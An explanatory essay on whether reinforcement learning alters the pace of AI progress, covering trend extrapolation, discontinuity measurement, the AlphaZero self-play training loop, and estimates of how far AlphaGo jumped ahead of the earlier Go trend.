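# Does reinforcement learning change the dynamics of AI progress?

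## Reinforcement learning, search and the case for smooth progress

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by reward. The system acts and receives a score for the outcome, and a learning algorithm then makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The method became famous through board games. In 2017 DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory, published AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random moves in Go, played only against itself, and reached superhuman strength after three days.

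Before the first AlphaGo program beat a top professional in 2016, Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). If a new training method can upset expectations that badly in one field, forecasts that extend past trends may be unreliable in others. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew roughly that lesson in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, while sceptics saw a good tool for a narrow problem. Since 2024 AI companies have also used reinforcement learning heavily on language models, which makes the dispute relevant to much more of AI.

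### From written rules to self-play

In supervised learning, a system trains on examples with the right answers attached until its own answers match. A Go program trained this way learns to predict an expert's next move from positions in expert games.

Hand-built game search needs no training examples, but it needs much human knowledge. A search examines possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation function gives each resulting position a number. Plaat traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in Stockfish, a leading chess program. People chose the features of a position to evaluate, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Each feature has a weight,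 set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation is the weighted sum. With a weight of 1 for a pawn and 5 for a rook, a side that is a rook up and two pawns down scores 3.

The search assumes that each player picks their own best move, a rule known as minimax. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of 0.5, then sees that the opponent could answer a second move by winning a rook, leaving the program with a score below 0.5. The program can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they could only lower that move's score further.

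This worked far better in chess than in Go. The advance in Go came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which samples lines of play, concentrates on those that look best so far, and updates its estimates as it goes.

Reinforcement learning replaces the written knowledge with experience. In 2013, for example, a program learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels, with the game score as its reward. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the system plays against itself or an earlier version of itself. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, plays both sides of a chess game and learns from the result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

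Games also have a standard measure of strength, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's chance of winning is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For *d* = 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so P is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, and the stronger player should win roughly three games in four. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In games with draws, a draw counts as half a win and P is the expected score. Ratings compare players only within one pool, and frequent draws in top-level chess compress the scale, as Silver and colleagues note. A point in chess therefore doesn't represent the same amount of progress as a point in Go.

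### The argument for extrapolation

Trend extrapolation means forecasting AI ability by assuming it will keep its past relationship to time or effort. Effort here covers researchers' work, money, data and compute (the amount of calculation used). The argument for this method is that progress is the sum of many improvements, most of them small, and the sum is steadier than any one of them.

Progress is steadier when it comes from many small, independent improvements than when it comes from a few big ones. Suppose a year's work on a chess program yields 25 independent improvements, worth 2 Elo points each on average with a standard deviation of 2. The year's total then averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 2 × √25 = 10, so nearly every year brings between 30 and 70 points. Now suppose the gains come from one big idea a year, with the same average of 50 points but a standard deviation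 of 50. Some years bring nothing and others bring 100 points or more. A forecaster can use the trend in the first case, provided that effort stays steady or grows at a steady rate, but there is hardly any trend to use in the second.

So the argument depends on how large the largest improvements are, which only evidence can settle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that extrapolation worked reasonably well for Moore's law, the long doubling trend in computer chips, and that the formulas relating AI performance to compute have held over several orders of magnitude. But the review criticizes extrapolation for assuming continuity, which means it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

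### What Grace measured

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), published four years before AlphaGo Zero, collected records of how software improves in logic problems, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. The table gives the main findings, with chess and Go listed separately.

| Task | Pace of improvement | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
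| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year, depending on problem type | Small; competition machines changed little |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | About 5.5 digits a year over two decades | Unclear; computing power rose ten-thousand-fold |
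| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation with some whole-number variables) | Speed doubled each year | None; tests used the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. In chess, the two effects can be separated fairly directly. On equal hardware, the program Rybka 4.1 was rated about 200 Elo points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. When the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved to much faster machines in 2008, the average program on its list gained 120 points.

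She also found that progress was incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years, but individual problems in the satisfiability contests improved unevenly. For the 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, two years apart, the ratio of the new best time to the old one was spread almost evenly between zero and one. Some problems were solved hardly any faster, some became trivial, and a few took two to ten times longer. The average still improved, though nearly three times as fast in 2009–2011 as in 2007–2009. In chess, virtually all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008.

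Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The physics examples come from a document that argued for funding such simulations, and mixed integer programming drew attention because it had improved so much. Grace advises treating such estimates as optimistic. Nearly all her data also concern outputs, with little on how many people worked on each problem or how hard they worked. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that ability rises smoothly with time than that it rises smoothly with effort.

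Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. As a chess program gets faster, the number of positions it examines can grow exponentially while its Elo rating grows linearly. Grace points out that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other.

### Jumps, slopes and inputs

People who think reinforcement learning changes the dynamics of AI progress may mean a jump in level, a change of slope or a change of inputs. A jump in level is a one-time gain above the trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate. A change of inputs is a change in what progress depends on, such as compute replacing human examples.

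A hypothetical program with a rating of 2,000 gains 50 points a year. In one scenario, a new method adds 300 points at once just after year 3, and the yearly gain then returns to 50. In the other, the method instead doubles the yearly gain to 100 points.

| Year | Old trend | Jump in level | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,150 | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 2,500 | 2,250 |
| 9 | 2,450 | 2,750 | 2,750 |
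| 15 | 2,750 | 3,050 | 3,350 |

In year 4, the jump looks much more important. By year 9 the two programs are level, and after that the one with the steeper slope leads by a growing margin. A single spectacular result is therefore weak evidence about long-run progress.

Real technologies sometimes both jump ahead of the trend and start improving at a different rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, includes a superconducting material from 1987. It raised the record temperature for superconductivity by as much as 140 years of progress at the old rate would have. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Book production in Western Europe also sped up after the printing press, and its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

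A change in the inputs to AI progress may not show up on such a chart at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress, and puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. A program that generates its own practice games needs no human game records, so a shortage of chips can hold it back but a shortage of records cannot. Two fields with identical curves so far could therefore diverge if they depend on different inputs, and a forecaster who looked only at the curves would not see this coming.

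### Measuring a jump in years

A gain of 300 Elo points and a gain of 20 kelvin have no common unit, so AI Impacts converts each into time. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* asks how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain, then subtracts the years that actually passed:

size of jump = (new level − old level) / old yearly rate − years elapsed.

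In the group's example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of more than ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation. The researchers generally start a new trend after two fast steps in a row, but not after one.

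By this measure, an improvement in a fast-moving field must be very large to reach the ten-year threshold. In the jump case, the hypothetical chess program gains 350 points between years 3 and 4. That is seven years of progress in one year, or a six-year discontinuity. The new version would score about 88 percent against the previous year's, yet the jump still falls short of the threshold. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in the Swedish association's actual ratings between 1984 and 2018. The 2008 jump was equivalent to four years of progress, and new hardware accounts for part of it.

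The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on the curve fitted to past progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the trend was hyperbolic, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. The choice of metric can also mislead, because a neglected measure can rise sharply the first time someone tries to improve it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses the claim that AlphaZero was a leap in playing several games with one system, and argues that it matters whether anyone had put effort into that ability before.

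AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found a jump of more than ten years' progress in 20 of them. Only ten events produced a jump that was both robust and larger than a century's progress. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. They suggest that a jump in any given technology and year is unlikely but far from impossible.

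### Smooth in compute, abrupt in time

All these calculations measure progress over time. Some jumps disappear when progress is measured against compute instead. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds 100 Elo points, roughly what Grace reports for Go programs in the middle of their range (further doublings add less). If developers double their compute every two years, strength rises by 50 points a year. A rich company then uses 64 times as much compute as anyone before it. That is six doublings, so its program gains 600 points, or twelve years of progress, in a single project. The new program is still exactly on the old line on a chart of strength against compute, so a forecast based on compute holds even though one based on dates fails.

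Some algorithms complicate this because they improve efficiency only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component at a time in small models and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

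Two innovations whose advantage depends on scale account for 88 percent of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured logarithmically. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

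This is a problem for the argument from many small steps. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and because that growth has been steady, one old invention can look like years of steady algorithmic progress. These results are uncertain because the models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the figures for 2023 are extrapolated a long way from those small models. Other methods are no more reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less training compute, and its estimates of the yearly reduction ranged from twofold to 400-fold. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer whose compute suddenly multiplies benefits both from the extra calculation and from its algorithms working better at the larger scale.

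## How AlphaZero learns by playing against itself

AlphaZero turns compute into playing strength by repeating one cycle. A neural network suggests moves, a search tests and corrects them, the program plays whole games against itself with the corrected moves, and training then adjusts the network toward what the search found. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced this cycle in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) two months later.

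### One cycle of training

The network takes a board position *s* and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

Here *f* is the network and θ is its parameters. The policy p lists a probability for each move, and p(a) is the probability of move *a*. The value v estimates the result for the player about to move, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). At the start θ is random, so both outputs are noise.

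The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in AlphaZero's training consists of 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that earlier simulations haven't visited. At each step it takes the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a)).

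N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that tried move *a* from this position, and ΣN is the total over all moves from that position. Q(a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, or zero if there were none. P(a) is the probability the network gives the move, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The exploration term is large for moves the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(a) grows.

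When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The program then passes the value back along the line of play, adding one to each N and updating each Q. The value changes sign from one move to the next, because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

In this invented example, a position has three legal moves, c is 1, and the network gives p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and v = 0.1. The table shows the search after 16 simulations, when √(ΣN) is 4.

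| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.22 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | −0.10 |

The next simulation tries B. If it reaches a position worth 0.5 to the player choosing the move, B's average rises to (5 × 0.20 + 0.5)/6 = 0.25 and its visit count to 6. If the averages then stay the same, the formula will have given A about 24 visits, B 75 and C 1 after 100 simulations. The search then has about three times as many visits to B as to A, even though the network alone gave A twice the probability of B.

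The visit counts become an improved policy, π:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all moves *b*. The temperature τ controls how varied the play is. At τ = 1, π is just each move's share of the visits, here (0.24, 0.75, 0.01). As τ approaches zero, the most-visited move gets all the probability. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, so that its games would differ, and afterwards always played the most-visited move.

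The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give a result z, which is 1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move in *s*. For every position in the game, the program stores *s*, π and z. Training adjusts θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + k · ‖θ‖².

The (z − v)² term measures how badly the network predicted the result. The term with π and log p is smallest when the network's policy equals the search's policy. The penalty on weights, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and k is a small constant, discourages the network from memorizing its training examples.

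If the player to move in the example goes on to win, z is 1. The value error is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and the policy part, using natural logarithms, is 1.05, for a total of 1.86 before the penalty. An update that moved p to (0.55, 0.36, 0.09) and v to 0.15 would cut the total to 1.66. Real updates change p and v less, and AlphaZero based each one on 4,096 positions.

One lucky win has little effect on v, because training fits v to the results of many games. Suppose the player to move wins 70 percent of games from similar positions and loses the rest. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value with the smallest average squared error is the expected result, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

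### Why the loop climbs

The loop works because the search plays better than the network alone. In the example, 100 simulations showed that B was better than A. After training on many such corrections, the network immediately gives moves like B a high probability, so the next search can use its simulations to look further ahead. That search then produces better targets for the next round of training. Computer scientists use the term "policy iteration" for this alternation between evaluating a policy and improving it, and the basic method dates from 1960.

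The first reliable information comes from the rules of the game. A network with random weights can't evaluate an opening position, but simulations near the end of a game reach finished positions, which the rules score correctly. Once the network has learned to evaluate positions close to the end, searches from slightly earlier positions can use its estimates, and the network learns to evaluate positions closer and closer to the opening.

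Silver and colleagues measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero's playing strength. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its highest-probability move without any search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The network had learned a great deal from search during training, but searching during play still added more than 2,000 points.

Self-play can keep improving the network only if search continues to add strength as training goes on. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues tested this with MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. They had networks from successive stages of training play with different amounts of search. In Go, longer searches improved play at every stage. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the benefit was smaller but also lasted throughout training.

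The same researchers trained separate Ms. Pac-Man networks with different numbers of search simulations per move. Those given more simulations learned faster, but even six per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough for rapid improvement. When the researchers replaced the search-based targets with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action without searching, the system learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

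### What could stall it

Progress stops when the search no longer finds a better move than the one the network would choose on its own. This would happen at perfect play, but it can happen earlier because the network's fixed size limits what it can represent, and the fixed number of simulations limits how much the search can correct.

The loop can also miss good moves. If the network gives an excellent move a probability of 0.001, then even after 800 simulations with c = 1, the move's exploration term is only 0.001 × √800, or about 0.03. If another move keeps a score above that, the search never tries the excellent one, so the network never learns about it. To deal with this, AlphaGo Zero adds noise at the start of each search, replacing P with 0.75p + 0.25η, where η is a random set of probabilities, so that the search might try any move.

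Noise isn't enough when rewards are very rare. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must perform a long series of correct actions before scoring. The human reference score was about 4,750. Self-play in board games largely avoids this problem because every game ends with a result, and even a beginner wins about half the time against an equally strong opponent.

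Another risk of self-play is that a new version may learn to beat the latest opponent but forget how to beat older ones, so that training cycles without progress. AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its latest 500,000 games, and a new network began generating games only if it won more than 55 percent of a 400-game match against the current best. An equally strong network would score that high by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Silver and colleagues reported smooth learning without the oscillations that earlier research had led them to expect. AlphaZero dropped the 55 percent test and updated a single network continually, which suggests that the test wasn't essential.

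Self-play can also leave errors uncorrected. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it evaluated as lost. If it resigned a winnable game, the mistake would go undetected, so the researchers disabled resignation in a tenth of games and adjusted the resignation threshold to keep mistaken resignations below 5 percent.

### From human games to a learned model

The original AlphaGo depended heavily on human play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three main stages of training, each on 50 GPUs (graphics chips suited to neural networks). First, a policy network spent about three weeks learning to predict human moves from 160,000 games on an internet Go server. It then played against earlier versions of itself for a day, after which it won more than 80 percent of games against the network trained only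 on human moves. Finally, a separate value network trained for a week on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

At this point AlphaGo used search only during actual play, not in training. The search combined the value network's estimate with rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end. On a single machine, the full program had a rating of 2,890, compared with 1,517 for the human-trained policy network alone. The human-trained network also worked better inside the search than the stronger network produced by self-play. The researchers attributed this to people considering a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move.

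AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, was a step toward the later training loop. Its value network learned from fast games that the whole program played against itself, and DeepMind repeated the procedure several times. AlphaGo Zero then used search to train both policy and value. It removed the human games, the rollouts and the handmade input features, such as a calculation of whether a ladder (a long chain of forced captures) would succeed. It also merged the policy and value networks into one.

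DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. After three days of training, a version with 20 residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days, a version with 40 blocks beat AlphaGo Master, which came after AlphaGo Lee and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. Secondary accounts sometimes confuse these results. Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data* credits the 100–0 score to the fortieth day, but the Nature paper and DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), attribute it to the three-day run.

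AlphaZero made AlphaGo Zero's method more general. AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting it. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, so AlphaZero dropped it. AlphaZero also estimated the expected result instead of the probability of winning, so that it could handle draws. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game but kept nearly all the settings the same.

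| Training run | Self-play games | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 4.9 million | 3 days | 64 GPUs for network updates |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 29 million | 40 days | 64 GPUs for network updates |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for updates |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for updates |
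| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for updates |

TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Chess training took nine hours on 5,000 of them, as much computation as one chip would do in five years. The Go run would have taken a single chip about 19 years. During chess training, the system finished roughly 1,400 games every second. Generating games took most of the hardware, because each move required hundreds of network evaluations. Training the network on those games took comparatively little.

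In Go, AlphaZero won 60 games to 40 against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. That result doesn't show that AlphaZero was stronger than the version trained for 40 days.

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each simulated move, list the legal moves, and recognize the end of a game. MuZero's search does all this with a learned model instead. The model converts the board into a set of numbers called a hidden state. For each simulated move, it predicts the next hidden state, any immediate reward, and the policy and value at that new state. The model is trained only to predict reward, policy and value up to five moves ahead, so the hidden state doesn't have to describe the board.

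MuZero used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for updates in each board game. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its learned model also worked in much longer searches than those used in training. MuZero still played Go as well as AlphaZero did with the exact rules when given up to ten seconds per move instead of a tenth of a second. But in Atari games, the benefit of extra search levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

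MuZero learned to plan without the rules, but to generate its experience it still needed a program that applied each game's rules. The program supplied the legal moves in the current position and the result at the end of the game.

### Self-play compared with human examples

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. The human-trained network improved faster at first and remained better at predicting human moves. It predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a set of professional games, against 49.0 percent for the network trained by three days of self-play. But the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. Its network also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

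Becoming better at Go therefore didn't always mean playing more like a human. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later abandoned some of them for variations that professionals hadn't known. It learned to handle ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

This experiment compares self-play with pure imitation, so it doesn't show that human games are useless or harmful as a starting point. AlphaGo Master is a closer test of that, because it used the same learning algorithm but trained on human games first. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days clearly beat Master, but Master also used rollouts and handmade features, so we can't tell from the match how much of the difference came from the human games.

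AlphaGo Zero's advantage over its predecessors came partly from its network design, not only from self-play. The researchers trained four networks on the same set of self-play games, varying only the design. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of layers with residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. Residual networks came from image recognition, not from work on self-play. Silver and Hassabis attributed the system's greater power and efficiency mainly to the change of algorithm, but these results suggest that network design also mattered a great deal. The figures can't simply be subtracted from the gap between the finished programs, though, because a better network also produces better games to learn from.

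### Older ideas in the loop

Self-play was about sixty years old when AlphaGo Zero appeared. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he began in the 1950s, learned to evaluate positions better partly by playing against itself. The program introduced an early form of temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects its estimate for one position using its estimate for a later one. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used the same principle to train a neural network to play backgammon and reached master level through self-play.

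The approach had worked less well in Go, where two self-play programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only weak amateur level. In chess, Meep learned by self-play from random starting weights and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. But Meep's designers had chosen which features of a position it evaluated, and like other learning chess programs of the time, it used an alpha-beta search with many handmade additions.

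Researchers had also trained networks to imitate a search before AlphaGo Zero. One group did so for Atari games in 2014, but its search stayed fixed and did not use the trained network. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber developed a method called expert iteration for the board game Hex, in work that first appeared a few months before the AlphaGo Zero paper. In their method, a tree search acts as the expert, a network learns to imitate it, and the improved network then guides the next search. Silver and colleagues acknowledge in the AlphaZero paper that this approach improved on the best earlier results in Hex.

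AlphaGo Zero was the first to make the combination work in full-sized Go, starting from random play, with a deep network that received only the stones on the board and their recent history. Faster graphics chips helped make this possible. According to Plaat, games researchers had widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful until those chips changed that around 2013. Better networks also changed which kind of search worked best. In chess, programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than those using alpha-beta search. Silver and colleagues suggest that the averaging in Monte Carlo tree search lets a network's errors partly cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search can carry the largest error back to the move under consideration.

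### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started without human games but still relied on human knowledge. Both had a perfect simulator of the rules, which gave them the legal moves, the position after any move and the final score. For Go, programmers had to choose a scoring system, because the usual human rules give no clear score when a game stops before the boundaries between territories are settled. They also set a maximum length for games.

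The network's design also reflected the games, since it received the board as a grid and processed it with layers developed for images. These layers apply the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board. This fits Go well, because a group of stones follows the same rules wherever it is. It fits chess less naturally, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move and pawns have special rules on certain ranks.

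People also chose the network's size, its learning rate and the number of simulations to run. For AlphaGo Zero, the researchers tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. The published training times leave out this earlier work. AlphaZero needed less tuning because it used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise, which the researchers scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

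AlphaZero therefore mainly changed the inputs, replacing expert games with a simulator and a large amount of compute. This made sense in Go and chess because programmers can write the rules down exactly, a computer can play millions of games cheaply, and the rules determine who won.

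## How far Go and chess programs departed from their earlier trends

By one informed estimate, AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the old trend in Go. In chess, AlphaZero beat the leading program by a margin that normally took one or two years of progress. The learning method was nearly the same in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the games themselves or from how much work people had already put into programs that play them.

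### Go before AlphaGo

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the extra stones the weaker player places on the board before the game. Among amateurs, one rank is worth about one stone. Learners hold kyu ranks, stronger amateurs hold dan ranks, and professionals have a separate dan scale with much smaller steps.

Go programs improved unevenly around Grace's average of one stone a year. In the Ing Cup, a computer Go contest that ran until 2000, the winning program went on to play strong young players, with larger prizes for winning at smaller handicaps. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and didn't change in another three. Later progress was steadier. Between 2009 and 2013 the program Zen gained close to one rank a year on an internet Go server. Most programs of this period came from individuals, pairs or university groups.

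DeepMind's programs were far above this level. Silver and colleagues rated them in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, was rated 3,144. AlphaGo Lee reached 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after its 40-day training run. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, was rated about 1,900 in a chart from DeepMind (2017).

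### Christiano's estimate

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about how abruptly AI is likely to improve. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expects jumps. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a leap AlphaGo was, and he tried to work out its size.

Christiano first measured Go progress in handicap stones. The best programs of 2012 played at 4 or 5 dan amateur level. About four years later, AlphaGo Fan was 4 or 5 stones stronger. One of those stones came from extra compute during play, so AlphaGo Fan was close to the old trend. AlphaGo Zero then added about eight more. Christiano estimated that this was 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend in total, attributed about three of those stones to compute, and suggested that AlphaGo Zero was six years ahead of schedule. He suspected that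 DeepMind's ratings exaggerated the margin, so he settled on about five years.

Yudkowsky distrusted Elo as the unit for measuring progress. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and whether the gap between amateur and professional Go players was larger in Elo than in handicap stones. He worried that people can search the past for a metric that makes a surprise look predictable. He considered Go programs' rise from 5 dan amateur to top professional strength in four years an enormous leap.

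Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed Elo difference, the 230 points that DeepMind equates with one stone, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo. But when he redid the calculation in Elo, he got a larger answer. He put AlphaGo Zero (which he calls AlphaZero) 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, and the old rate at about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

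16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead of schedule.

At least two of those 11 years came from better hardware during play. Ratings based on games between related programs also tend to exaggerate differences at the top, since a new version may be especially good at beating its predecessor. With these corrections, Christiano thought seven to nine years sounded right. He later added a note giving ten as his best guess, without a separate calculation, and conceded that this was much more than five.

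The change of unit accounts for little of the increase. At 230 points per stone, 3,200 points is about 14 stones, nine more than the old trend would have added in five years. Subtracting the three stones that Christiano first attributed to compute gives his original figure of six. The estimate rose mainly because he assumed a slower old rate (200 points a year instead of one stone, or 230 points) and deducted two years for hardware instead of three. Modest changes to rough inputs can therefore move the answer by several years, and can move it across the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for a substantial discontinuity.

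The 11 years also accumulated over several programs. The table applies Christiano's rate of 200 points a year to each program, counting from October 2012. It uses the starting rating implied by his gap of 3,200 points, and the last column doesn't deduct anything for hardware.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Gain | Years gained on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best programs of 2012 | October 2012 | 1,985 | – | – |
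| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,159 | 2.8 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 0.9 |

No single step comes close to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. If DeepMind had published only the last program, the same progress would look like one 11-year jump. The table fits a short period of very fast progress better than a single leap. Programs gained more than 2,000 points in the two years after the Fan Hui match.

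Measured in years of progress, the largest gain came with AlphaGo Master, which trained on human games before it played against itself. Starting from random play added the least. Master already used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design, so the table is consistent with a large effect from training on the results of search. But it gives little support to the popular idea that Go programs improved so much because they stopped learning from people.

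### Hardware, staff and data

Some of the gain came from DeepMind spending more than anyone had spent on Go before. Miles Brundage made this argument in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* in March 2016, just before the match against Lee Sedol. He proposed adjusting for hardware, team size and training data before judging the size of the advance.

Hardware made the most difference. The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested at the time ran on 1,920 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program had used. DeepMind's published comparison with rival programs used a single-machine AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and eight GPUs. Crazy Stone used somewhat fewer CPUs and no GPUs. Brundage pointed out that with one GPU instead of eight, the single-machine AlphaGo would have ranked only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no higher than the newest version of Zen.

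The one-GPU version of AlphaGo may have been more than slightly better than its rivals. With two seconds per move, it had a rating of about 2,200, roughly 300 points above Crazy Stone's level on DeepMind's 2017 chart. That gap equals a year and a half of progress at the old rate. But more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from there to well over 3,000, taking it from strong amateur to professional level.

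DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most Go programs had one or two authors. The team included researchers who knew both Go and computer Go very well, and it had a large collection of human games to train its program on. Brundage thought we should expect such a team to beat a trend set by hobbyists and small academic teams.

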